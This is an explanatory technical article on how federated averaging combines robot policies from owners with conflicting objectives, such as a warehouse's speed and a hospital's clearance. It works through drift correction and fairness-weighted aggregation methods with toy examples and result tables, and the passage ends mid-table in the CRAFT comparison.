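# Whose objectives survive when robot policies from many owners are averaged into one

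## How robot policies from many owners are combined

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties keep to themselves. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a server, which averages them and sends the average back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for phones, where the useful data are private messages and photos. Robotics groups have since adopted it because robot data is expensive to collect and its owners often have reasons to keep it confidential.

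Suppose three owners of the same model of mobile robot train it together. A warehouse wants its robots to move goods as fast as possible. A hospital wants its robots to keep a wide distance from people, even if every trip takes longer. A small workshop needs its robots to handle odd-shaped parts that the other two don't have. All three need a robot that grasps reliably and avoids collisions, but none has enough data to train one alone, and none will share its camera recordings. They use federated learning instead, so each owner trains the policy on its own data and a server combines the three sets of parameters into one policy for all of them. Whether that policy still keeps its distance from patients, or can still hold the workshop's parts, depends on how the server combines the parameters.

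The example is invented, but parts of it exist. *Machine Learning* (2023), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes five robotic picking stations, two at the institute and three at the automation company Festo, that learned to grasp unfamiliar articles by exchanging parameters but no images. The stations all had the same goal, so the project did not test what happens when goals differ. Stapp (2026) reports in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* that large buyers of industrial robots now negotiate over training rights, because a site's data blends into a vendor's shared model and there is no straightforward way to measure or remove one site's contribution.

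### What each owner trains

A policy is a function from what a robot observes to what it does next. In *FLAME*'s simulated experiments with robot arms (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025), the policy took in a small camera image and the positions of the arm's joints, and it output joint velocities and a command to open or close the gripper. The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which training changes.

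One way to do that is imitation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the common procedure: a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and the actions. The network then predicts the action at each recorded moment, and training shrinks the gap between the prediction and what the person did. If client $k$ (an owner's participant in the training) holds $n_k$ such moments, with observations $o_i$ and recorded actions $a_i$, a typical loss is

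$$F_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the action the policy would have taken. The formula has no term for speed or for clearance. If the hospital's operators swing wide around people, the clearance is in the $a_i$, along with everything else about how those operators drive.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which replaces demonstrations with a score. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard model. The robot is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. A transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ governs which state comes next, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to what the robot just did. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

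$$J_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R_k(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now. Here the owner does write the goal down. The warehouse might give a point per delivered box and charge a little for each second; the hospital might subtract points whenever the robot comes within a meter and a half of someone.

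Either way the client ends up with a function of $\theta$ to improve, which is its objective. (A return to maximize becomes a loss to minimize with a change of sign, so $F_k$ can stand for both.)

### One round of averaging

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the standard procedure. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current shared policy $\theta$ to the clients taking part. With many clients this is often a random sample; Bou Betran and colleagues drew 20 out of 400 each time.
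2. Each client copies $\theta$ and trains the copy on its own data for a number of local steps. In the simplest form a step is $\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k-\eta\nabla F_k(\theta_k)$, a small move of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the client's own loss fastest.
3. Each client sends back its $\theta_k$, or just the difference from the $\theta$ it received, along with its number of samples.
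4. The server computes the new shared policy $\theta=\sum_k p_k\theta_k$, where the aggregation weights $p_k$ add up to one, and the next round starts from there.

Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, ran this loop on large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They used eight clients in simulation and 250 local steps per round. When they trained all the parameters of their largest model, a single exchange was about 7 gigabytes.

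The average of two neural networks is often terrible. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each, with no overlap. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average did badly. When they started from the same ones, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either parent. This is why the first step above returns every client to a common starting point. The test was an easy one for averaging, though, because both networks learned from random draws of the same set of digits, so the two clients in effect had the same objective.

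### Who gets how much say

The usual weight is the client's share of the data, $p_k=n_k/n$, where $n$ is the total number of samples. This choice is reasonable because it makes $\sum_k p_kF_k(\theta)$ the average loss over all clients' samples, which is also what centralized training (one policy, all data pooled) would minimize.

It also gives the largest fleet the most say, assuming that the largest fleet records the most. Say the warehouse has 8,000 recorded trips, the hospital 1,500 and the workshop 500. The weights are then 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Now take a toy policy with a single parameter, the distance in meters at which the robot passes a person, and suppose local training brings the three copies to 0.4, 1.5 and 0.6. The server's average is

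$$0.80\times0.4+0.15\times1.5+0.05\times0.6=0.575 .$$

The hospital asked for a clearance of 1.5 meters and gets less than 60 centimeters. A real policy has millions or billions of parameters, none of which directly represents the clearance, so the effect of averaging on behavior is much harder to predict than in this example. Each parameter is still averaged in the same way.

A similar problem arises with hospitals' medical data. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that when dataset sizes vary a lot, weighting by size can under-represent the smaller clients and tilt the shared model toward the dominant ones.

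The common alternative is to weight every client equally, which in the toy example gives a clearance of 0.83 meters. Privacy is sometimes the motive. As *Federated Automatic Differentiation* (2023) explains, certain privacy methods need uniform weights, because they rely on a cap on how much any one client can change the result and the cap is easier to control when all clients count the same. Equal weights can also just work better. In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), on an image dataset called Pets, the smaller half of the clients held 43.4% of the weight under FedAvg; raising that to half improved accuracy by 1.37 percentage points, with a gain in all ten runs. (That is image recognition with a mild imbalance, so it's a hint for robotics at best.)

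Neither weighting by data nor uniform weighting accounts for how much an objective matters. An owner can gain influence under the first by logging more often, and under the second by registering each of its buildings as a separate client.

### What reaches the server

In step 3, the client sends parameters and a sample count, but no reward function, speed limit or statement of what the owner is trying to do. The hospital's wish for clearance can affect the shared policy only through the difference between the $\theta$ it received and the $\theta_k$ it returned.

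If the hospital enforces its clearance with separate safety software that overrides the policy, and trains the policy on speed alone, its update contains no information about clearance. An update also leaves out any rule that never came into play during local training, for example because the recordings show only empty corridors. An odd-looking update from the workshop could result from unusual parts, a badly mounted camera or a careless operator, and FedAvg gives it the same weight in each case.

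A server could learn something about its clients by inspecting their updates. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, an update reveals exactly which words a user typed. Some methods use what updates reveal, such as *FedDRMan* (2026), a method for robot arms that groups clients by how compatible their updates are and keeps a separate model for each group. But two owners who want the same thing can send very different updates if their cameras are mounted at different angles, so the groups don't necessarily reflect shared goals. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents the server from inspecting any single owner's update by revealing only the sum.

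### How owners differ

The literature's word for all differences between clients is heterogeneity, which lumps together things that matter in quite different ways.

- Tasks. The warehouse moves boxes and the workshop handles parts that no other client has ever recorded.
- Layouts and dynamics, meaning what a site looks like and how it responds to the robot. Corridor width and lighting belong here, and so do friction and the mass of objects, both of which *FLAME* can vary. In the reinforcement-learning model, dynamics are the transition probabilities $P$.
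- Rewards. Two owners can face the same situation and score the same action differently.
- Constraints, which are limits a site's robots must keep to whatever the reward, such as a speed cap near patients.
- Hardware and operator habits. Duan and colleagues collected demonstrations at three sites on the same model of low-cost arm. For one wrist joint, the recorded commands at two of the sites lay about 102 degrees apart, with no overlap, because of how each arm was calibrated and how each operator worked.

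Theoretical work separates some of the differences between clients. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which analyzes one reinforcement-learning algorithm, gives each client its own transition probabilities and reward function, and measures differences in dynamics separately from differences in rewards. Robot experiments rarely separate them as clearly. *ForgeVLA* (2026) attributes the severity of the problem in robotics to wide variation in tasks, robot bodies and environments between clients.

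*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey, distinguishes two ways that clients can differ. In the first, clients have different inputs, but the right answer for any given input is the same everywhere, so a single model can in principle learn it all. In the second, the same input has different right answers for different clients, so some form of personalization (a policy that differs at least partly from client to client) may be essential. For example, a narrow corridor and a wide one look different on camera, so one policy can learn to handle both. But a person standing two meters ahead can look much the same in the warehouse and the hospital, and the two owners want the robot to respond differently. Unless something in the input indicates whose building the robot is in, a single policy cannot satisfy both owners, however much it is trained.

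Heterogeneity of any kind produces client drift, the movement of client models away from one another during local steps. If each client took one gradient step per round, averaging the results would equal one step on the weighted average of all the losses. But clients take hundreds of steps so that they can communicate less often, and each step moves a client's copy closer to that client's own optimum. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the server's average then moves toward the mean of the clients' separate optima, which in general is not the point where the average loss is lowest. The paper also proves that noise and absent clients are not the cause, since the drift persists when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all of its data.

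### What it means for an objective to survive

Whether an owner's objective survives depends on how the shared policy scores on that owner's measure at that owner's site. The measure has to include what the owner cares about. For example, a hospital that counts only completed deliveries would not notice if its robots lost a meter of clearance.

An average over all owners is not enough, because it can hide losses for some of them. Suppose that federated training raises the warehouse's success rate by 5 percentage points and lowers the hospital's and the workshop's by 10 each. With the weights above, the average still rises by 2 points. Researchers often report such pooled scores. Duan and colleagues, for instance, score their shared policy in simulation on all 40 tasks together. They score clients separately, on the five tasks each owns, only when each client keeps part of the policy to itself.

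The owner's score needs to be compared with two baselines. The first is a policy the owner trains alone on its own data, which is its practical alternative to joining. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason to expect a gain over this baseline, which is that robots learning in isolation waste the experience of the rest of the group. The workshop, with its 500 trips, has the most to gain from the others' general grasping skill, and perhaps also the most to lose on its own parts. The second baseline is a policy trained centrally on pooled data. If that policy serves the hospital well and the averaged one doesn't, the averaging is at fault. If both serve it badly, the problem is more likely the use of one policy for all three owners, and a better averaging rule may not help.

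Researchers and owners have four broad answers to uneven results. The first is to accept a single shared policy, on the view that owners gain more from one another's experience than they lose in fit. The second is to keep the single policy but give badly served owners more influence over it. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) reviews rules that do this by putting more weight on clients with high losses or correcting any update that would set a client back. The third, more decentralized answer is to share only part of the policy, or to use the shared policy as a starting point, and let each owner do the remaining training locally. The fourth is to let owners choose whom they train with, which appeals most to competing companies that worry about improving a rival's robots for free.

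## The case for one shared policy

Most of what a robot has to learn is the same in every building. The warehouse, the hospital and the workshop need different speeds and clearances, but those are a small part of what the network learns. If the averaged policy works badly in the hospital, someone who favors a single policy will therefore suspect the training procedure first. They will try to improve the averaging, and consider a separate policy for the hospital only if that fails.

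Pooling should also help small owners most. When a model learns from noisy examples, the part of its error that comes from having too few examples shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. If robots at all three sites had the same thing to learn, pooling their 10,000 trips would cut this error by a factor of about 4.5 for the workshop, which has 500 trips of its own, and 2.6 for the hospital, which has 1,500. The error would fall by only about a tenth for the warehouse, which already has 8,000.

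A single policy can also be used at a new site that has no data to personalize it with. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* that policies trained on large and diverse datasets can act in varied real-world environments. Fine-tuning such a policy on a few demonstrations of a new task often makes it overfit, so that it loses older abilities and generalizes poorly even within the new task. This gives a new owner a reason to use the shared policy unchanged. But these broadly trained policies fall short on tasks missing from their training data, so an owner with parts that nobody else has handled would still have to tune the policy.

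### Why an average of networks can work

All of this assumes that averaging doesn't wreck the network. Let every client start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and write $\theta_k=\theta_0+\delta_k$ for the place where client $k$ ends up. As long as the change $\delta$ is small, the robot's action changes almost in proportion to it:

$$\pi_{\theta_0+\delta}(o)\approx\pi_{\theta_0}(o)+J(o)\,\delta ,$$

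where $J(o)$ holds the derivatives of the action with respect to the parameters. Putting the clients' average change into this formula gives

$$\pi_{\sum_k p_k\theta_k}(o)\approx\sum_k p_k\,\pi_{\theta_k}(o).$$

For small parameter changes, averaging the parameters is about the same as averaging the actions. The squared error of an averaged action is never larger than the weighted average of the clients' squared errors, and it is smaller if the clients err in different directions.

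Starting from a pretrained policy helps because a network that already recognizes objects and moves the arm sensibly needs only small adjustments at each site, so the clients stay close together and the approximation holds. But the neglected terms grow with the square of the distance moved, so long local training can still make the approximation inaccurate.

Averaging two good actions can also produce a bad one. If the warehouse's copy passes a person on the left and the hospital's copy passes on the right, the average steers toward the person.

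### Networks that trained separately

Without a common start, averaging can fail even when two networks do exactly the same thing. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$\pi(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With $w=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, the output equals $x$. Swapping the two units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$, and the output is still $x$. Averaging the two networks sets every parameter to zero, so the output is zero for every input.

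The order of the hidden units has no effect on what a network computes, and separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same order. A layer of 512 units has so many possible orders that the number runs to more than a thousand digits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fleet Policy Learning via Weight Merging and an Application to Robotic Tool-Use*, deal with this by reordering each network's units before averaging. Their algorithm, FLEET-MERGE, works like this:

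1. The server averages the networks under their current orderings (at first, the orderings they came with) to get a reference network.
2. Some of the robots each search for a better ordering, using only their own data. They blend their reordered network with the reference in random proportions and adjust the ordering so that the blends imitate the demonstrations well. To make gradient descent possible, the algorithm allows "soft" orderings, in which a unit can go partly to one position and partly to another.
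3. Each soft ordering is then replaced by the nearest true one, and the server averages again.

These policies are often recurrent, meaning they carry a memory from one moment to the next. Reordering the units in a recurrent layer therefore also requires rearranging the weights that feed the layer's past state back into it.

The largest test used Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks. A single merged policy performed well on nearly all of them. It succeeded about as often as a policy trained on the pooled data, and about as often as 50 policies trained on one task each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that FLEET-MERGE outperformed the baseline methods by more than 50% across their experiments.

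Performing "on par" with an owner's own policy means that merging did little harm, which is impressive for 50 tasks in one network, but also that each task gained little from the other 49. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between pooled and separate training narrowed as the data grew, so any benefit from pooling would have to appear where data is scarce. A merged policy may be more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. In the team's tool-use experiments (wrench, hammer, spatula and knife), better merged policies also gave better results after fine-tuning on a small held-out dataset.

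### How much drift costs

Clients that start from the same model can still drift apart during the hundreds of local steps that follow. Much of the theory predicted that this would badly hurt training, because its error bounds grew with heterogeneity, measured by how far the clients' gradients lie from their mean. But FedAvg still worked on real data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the clients' movements, even when large, can cancel out when averaged.

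Place every client at $\theta^*$, the point where the weighted average loss is lowest. Let each take $H$ local steps, then average the results. If the average lands back on $\theta^*$, FedAvg can rest there, however far the individual copies wandered. The distance by which it misses, divided by the step size and the number of steps, is the "average drift at optimum", $\rho$. For losses shaped like a bowl with a single minimum, Wang, Das and colleagues prove that the squared distance from $\theta^*$ after $T$ rounds is of order

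$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T}{16\kappa}\min\{\kappa,H\}\Big)+\rho^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how stretched the bowl is, and clients compute exact gradients. The first term dies away with more rounds. Heterogeneity enters only through $\rho$, which stayed close to zero on a handwriting dataset and a collection of Stack Overflow posts, even as the number of local steps rose. At rounds 50 and 100 of training on the handwriting data, the older style of bound was about ten times too large.

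Their central example assumes that the right answer to any input is the same for every client, which rules out the disagreement between the warehouse and the hospital over clearance. Handwriting is also an easy case for a shared policy, since people who write a letter differently still mostly agree on which letter it is.

The one-parameter policy from the earlier example shows when drift does damage. Suppose each owner has the loss $F_k(\theta)=\tfrac12 h_k(\theta-a_k)^2$, where $a_k$ is its preferred clearance (0.4, 1.5 and 0.6 meters) and $h_k$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. If all three losses are equally steep, $\rho$ is exactly zero and FedAvg finds the minimum of the average loss, at 0.575 meters. If the hospital's loss is four times as steep as the others, the minimum moves to 0.86 meters. FedAvg still reaches it with one local step per round, but with ten steps of size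 0.1 it settles at 0.64, and with hundreds it returns to 0.575. With that many steps, every client reaches its own optimum in every round, so the steepness of its loss no longer affects the result.

Researchers now study differences in steepness as a separate subject, called second-order heterogeneity, and *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) cites work on it. It also cites a 2023 paper whose title describes federated averaging's effectiveness as "still unreasonable", so the 2022 explanation did not settle the question.

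### Correcting the drift

FedProx takes the simplest approach. Each client minimizes its own loss plus a penalty for leaving the shared policy $\theta$:

$$F_k(\theta_k)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta_k-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

In the example with the steep hospital loss, if clients solve this problem fully in each round, $\mu=1$ brings the result to 0.65 meters and $\mu=10$ to 0.80. The result approaches the right answer of 0.86 as $\mu$ grows, but doesn't reach it at any finite $\mu$. The penalty also slows every client. With $\mu=10$, the warehouse's copy moves one eleventh of the way to its own optimum per round.

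SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each step instead. It uses control variates, which are stored estimates of a known bias that one can subtract. In one version, each client remembers $c_k$, its gradient at the last shared policy it received, and the server keeps their weighted average $c$. A local step becomes

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\eta\,\big(\nabla F_k(\theta_k)-c_k+c\big).$$

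The client subtracts its own usual pull and adds the group's. After local training, it updates $c_k$ and sends the change to the server along with its parameters. In the example, this settles at 0.86 meters even with hundreds of local steps. The method roughly doubles the traffic, which matters for large robot models. Clients must also keep $c_k$ between rounds, which is more practical for a few robot owners than for millions of phones that may rarely rejoin training.

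The gains on real data have been modest. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, give 44.41% accuracy for SCAFFOLD and 42.62% for FedAvg on an image benchmark with strongly skewed clients. Wang, Das and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the two performed about equally on many realistic datasets. Nor is it enough to make the clients' models more alike. In one experiment that Sun and Tao describe, a change to the clients' starting points reduced the distance between their models and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. (FedNova addresses a separate distortion, which arises when clients do unequal amounts of local work.)

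*Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) brought drift correction to vision-language-action models, the same kind of image-and-instruction network that Duan and colleagues trained. It treats training as a consensus problem, in which every client has its own copy of the model and all copies must end up equal to the shared one.

1. Each client takes the gap between the model it last submitted and the new shared policy $\theta$, and adds it to a running total $u_k$.
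2. It trains for 100 steps on $F_k(\theta_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_k-\theta+u_k\rVert^2$.
3. It stretches its move away from $\theta$ by a factor of 1.8, which can speed up convergence, and sends the resulting model plus $u_k$.
4. The server takes the plain mean of what it receives.

With $u_k$ fixed at zero, step 2 would be FedProx. The running total $u_k$ removes the remaining bias. A client whose policy keeps ending up on the same side of the shared policy is pushed back harder each round, until the two coincide. The server needs only the sum of the model and $u_k$, so the traffic is the same as FedAvg's. In a timing test, a round took 81.7 seconds, compared with 81.2 for FedAvg.

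Li and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, giving each of ten clients one task. The table shows success rates averaged over the four suites. DiLoCo is a rival method in which the server applies momentum to the averaged update.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.8% | 64.8% |
| DiLoCo | 84.0% | 59.0% |
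| Co-VLA | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Centralized training | 85.0% | 74.3% |

The results in the fine-tuning column don't fit the pretraining argument well. When clients started from a common pretrained policy, the gap between FedAvg and centralized training was 9.5 points, up from about 5 when they trained from scratch. The likely reason is LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a change to them as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. FedAvg averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately. If one client has $B=A=1$ and another has $B=A=-1$, both have learned a change of 1, but the averaged factors are zero and so is their product. Co-VLA avoids most of this problem by bringing the clients' factors into agreement.

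Matching centralized training took a lot more computation, though. In the runs from scratch, the ten clients together processed 15 times as many training samples as the centralized run.

The best evidence for one shared policy comes from a test on a physical arm. Four clients each held 50 demonstrations of a different task (stacking, pick-and-place, sorting or folding). Over 40 trials per task, FedAvg's policy stacked successfully 62.5% of the time, Co-VLA's 97.5% and the centralized one 92.5%. Every method did well on the other three tasks. All three methods used the same data and network, so FedAvg's poor stacking came from how it combined the clients. If stacking had been incompatible with the other tasks, the centralized policy should have struggled with it too.

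Li and colleagues came closest to testing separate owners, using recordings from four sources with different robots and very unequal amounts of data. They measured how far each policy's predicted actions were from the recorded ones, relative to centralized training. A positive number means a larger error than with centralized training.

| Source | Share of data | FedAvg | Co-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
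| FMB | 13.9% | +4.9% | −1.2% |
| Jaco Play | 15.7% | +7.2% | +1.9% |
| Berkeley Bridge | 23.5% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Fractal | 46.9% | +4.9% | +5.5% |

Co-VLA helped the two smallest contributors most, while the largest did slightly worse than under FedAvg. Li and colleagues suggest that consensus may reduce the effects of unequal data. Weighting may also matter, because Co-VLA's server weights every client equally, so Fractal gets a quarter of the weight despite supplying almost half of the data. These results are errors on recordings, not robot trials, and the comparison is with pooled training, not with a policy trained only on FMB's data.

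### Where better averaging stops helping

In all the robot tests above, one policy can meet every client's demands. In LIBERO, the written instruction specifies the task, so the network doesn't have to choose between stacking and sorting. No two clients required different actions in the same situation with the same instruction.

When they do, the methods still converge, but to a compromise. If the losses are equally steep, the example has no average drift to correct, and FedAvg and SCAFFOLD both settle on 0.575 meters, although the hospital wanted 1.5. A $\rho$ near zero therefore doesn't show that the owners agree. Wang, Das and colleagues recommend considering personalized models when $\rho$ is very large, but the hospital has reason to want one here even though $\rho$ is zero.

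With the steeper hospital loss, SCAFFOLD converges to 0.86 meters. The gradients there are −2.55 for the hospital, 0.46 for the warehouse and 0.26 for the workshop, and they sum to zero when weighted by 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. Sun and Tao note that client gradients at the global optimum can be large and cancel like this. The optimization has succeeded, because the average loss cannot go any lower. The hospital could still lower its own loss by moving further from people, but the correction term $c_k$ cancels its gradient in that direction at every local step. A server running SCAFFOLD without secure aggregation could read the stored $c_k$ to see which owners' objectives still conflict with the shared policy, but the algorithm uses these terms only to keep the clients from moving away from that policy.

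## The case for weighting owners more fairly

The hospital objects to the average as a goal, so better optimization won't get it the clearance it wants. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) warns that averaging parameters from clients in different environments can pull them toward an "average" behavior that may be unsafe for some of them.

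Suppose the three owners could choose between two finished policies, with these success rates on their own tasks:

| Owner | Share of data | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Hospital | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| Workshop | 5% | 30% | 70% |

The data-weighted mean is 86.5 for X and 78.75 for Y, so FedAvg's objective favors X, which fails at 70% of the workshop's tasks. Switching from Y to X raises the warehouse's score by 15 points, which adds 12 points to the mean, and lowers the workshop's score by 40 points, which subtracts only 2.

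Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, questioned whether data shares are the right target. They imagine a model trained mostly on expensive phones, which software engineers favor, but used mostly by people with other phones. Robot logs have the same weakness. The warehouse made 80% of the recordings, but that may not match its share of the policy's use next year.

### Changing the weights

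The simplest remedy is to weight all owners equally. The means become 61.7 for X and 75 for Y, so Y wins. But the workshop's 500 trips then count as much as the warehouse's 8,000, and a large network can memorize 500 trips. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) compared equal weights with their own method, described below. Equal weights tended to make accuracy more even across clients on the training data but less even on the test data. The researchers suggest that overfitting to small clients explains this.

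Agnostic federated learning, the method of Mohri and colleagues, doesn't fix the weights in advance. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(\theta),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of weightings the server wants to guard against. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible weighting, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the server minimizes the loss of the worst-off client. By that standard Y wins easily, 70 to 30. Training works like a two-player game. At each step the parameters $\theta$ move to lower the weighted loss, while the weights $\lambda$ shift toward the clients whose losses are high.

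Mohri and colleagues show with a small example that more data can't make up for the wrong target. Two clients see the same input, but the right answer is always "yes" for the first and "yes" half the time for the second. Each client's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, averaged over its cases. A model that minimizes the average loss across the two clients predicts "yes" with probability 3/4, which gives the second client a loss of 0.84. Predicting "yes" with probability 1/2 lowers the worst loss to 0.69, and this gap remains even with unlimited samples.

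This protection loosens the bound on test error. One term in Mohri and colleagues' bound grows with $\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k^2/n_k}$. With data-proportional weights and 10,000 trips in total, this is $\sqrt{1/10{,}000}$. With all the weight on the workshop, it is $\sqrt{1/500}$, about 4.5 times larger. Pooling was supposed to reduce the workshop's error by the same factor, so giving the workshop all the weight loses that gain. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the guarantee is loose when each client has only a few hundred samples. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping small clients, and they add a penalty for weights that stray far from the data shares.

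Li, Sanjabi and colleagues offer something between the mean and the worst client, called q-fair federated learning. It minimizes

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}F_k(\theta)^{q+1},$$

where $q$ sets how much extra attention high losses get. At $q=0$ this is the ordinary weighted mean, and for very large $q$ the worst client dominates. The gradient is $\sum_k p_kF_k^q\nabla F_k$, so in effect each client's weight is $p_kF_k^q$. Take the failure rate as the loss and set $q=1$. Under policy X, the warehouse's share of the influence falls from 80% to 30%, while the hospital's rises from 15% to 44% and the workshop's from 5% to 26%. (Gradient training would need a smoother loss than the failure rate, but the arithmetic is the same.) As a client's loss falls, so does its weight, which may be why the method overfits small clients less than equal weights do.

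The objective is 0.0253 for X and 0.0229 for Y, so Y wins narrowly. X would win if $q$ were below about 0.88. The choice of $q$ therefore determines which owner's interests prevail, and the formula does not specify the right $q$.

In this method, each client sends the server its update and its loss $F_k$ on the model it received. The server multiplies the update by $F_k^q$ and adjusts the step size so that it doesn't need retuning for every $q$. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, vehicle sensor data, tweets and the lines of Shakespeare's characters. Each cell below gives accuracy at $q=0$ and then at the chosen $q$.

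| Dataset | Chosen q | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Vehicle | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The worst-off clients in the vehicle data gained a lot, and the others lost almost nothing. But the useful values of $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so an operator would have to find a suitable one by trial.

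The same idea applies to rewards. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train agents in a shared environment and weight each one by $1/(\nu+V_i)^\alpha$, where $V_i$ is its expected return and $\nu$ is a constant that keeps the sum positive. Agents that already do well get less weight. The agents don't average parameters, so the paper doesn't test federated learning, though its objective is related.

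### Updates that harm no client

Another approach is to check each update before applying it. *AdaFed* (2024) points out that a weighted average of gradients may not be a descent direction for every client, so a step along it can raise some clients' losses. Common-descent rules search for a step that lowers every participating client's loss.

A policy with just two parameters is enough to show how they work. The warehouse's update is $(1,0)$ and the hospital's is $(-0.6,0.8)$. Leaving the workshop out, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an average of $(0.68,0.16)$. The inner product of this average with the hospital's update is

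$$0.68\times(-0.6)+0.16\times0.8=-0.28.$$

A negative inner product means the server moves partly against the direction the hospital wanted, so a small step raises the hospital's loss.

Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, start from the worst-client rule but subtract each client's loss in the previous round, so the rule protects the client that makes the least progress, regardless of how high its loss is. The server scales all the updates to the same length and chooses the weights that make their combination as short as possible. In the example, the result is $(0.2,0.4)$, whose inner product with each update is 0.2. If the shortest combination has length zero, no small step helps everyone, and training stops at a Pareto-stationary point. Hu and colleagues also let the operator limit how far the weights may move from preset ones, because fixed weights may give a better average.

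"No harm" is weaker protection than it sounds, because it depends on where training starts. In the one-parameter clearance example, any distance between 0.4 and 1.5 meters is Pareto-stationary, since moving either way hurts someone. A common-descent rule that starts at zero and takes small steps stops near 0.4 meters, the warehouse's preferred distance. If it starts at 2 meters, it stops near 1.5, the hospital's preferred distance. The rule would also never move from policy X to policy Y, because the warehouse would lose 15 points. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) classifies FedMGDA+ as egalitarian, but a rule that can leave the owners at 95, 60 and 30 does little to equalize results.

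### CRAFT

Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, define a conflict as a negative inner product between a client's update and the aggregate. Their server works as follows:

1. It scales each client's update to length one, giving $u_k$.
2. It sets a target $\rho_k>0$ for each client, by default the client's share of the data among those taking part, and requires the new update $g$ to satisfy $u_k\cdot g=\rho_k$ for all of them.
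3. Many updates usually meet these requirements, because a network has far more parameters than there are clients. The server picks the one closest to its own previous update, $\hat g$, scaled to length one.

If the rows of the matrix $U$ are the scaled client updates, step 3 has an exact solution,

$$g=\hat g+U^{\dagger}(\rho-U\hat g),$$

where $U^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest correction that works. CRAFT does this separately for each layer of the network. In the two-parameter example only one update fits, $(0.8,0.85)$. Its inner product with the warehouse's update is 0.8, and with the hospital's it is 0.2. The warehouse still has four times the pull, but the server no longer moves against the hospital.

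The main tests used image classification with 1,000 clients. The table compares accuracy on handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and on photos of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), where the mix of objects varied widely between clients.

| Rule | FEMNIST, mean | FEMNIST, worst 10% | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.0% | 30.5% | 35.6% | 1.5% |
| Agnostic | 54.8% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
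| q-fair | 55.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 1.9% |
| FedMGDA+ | 38.6% | 13.3% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
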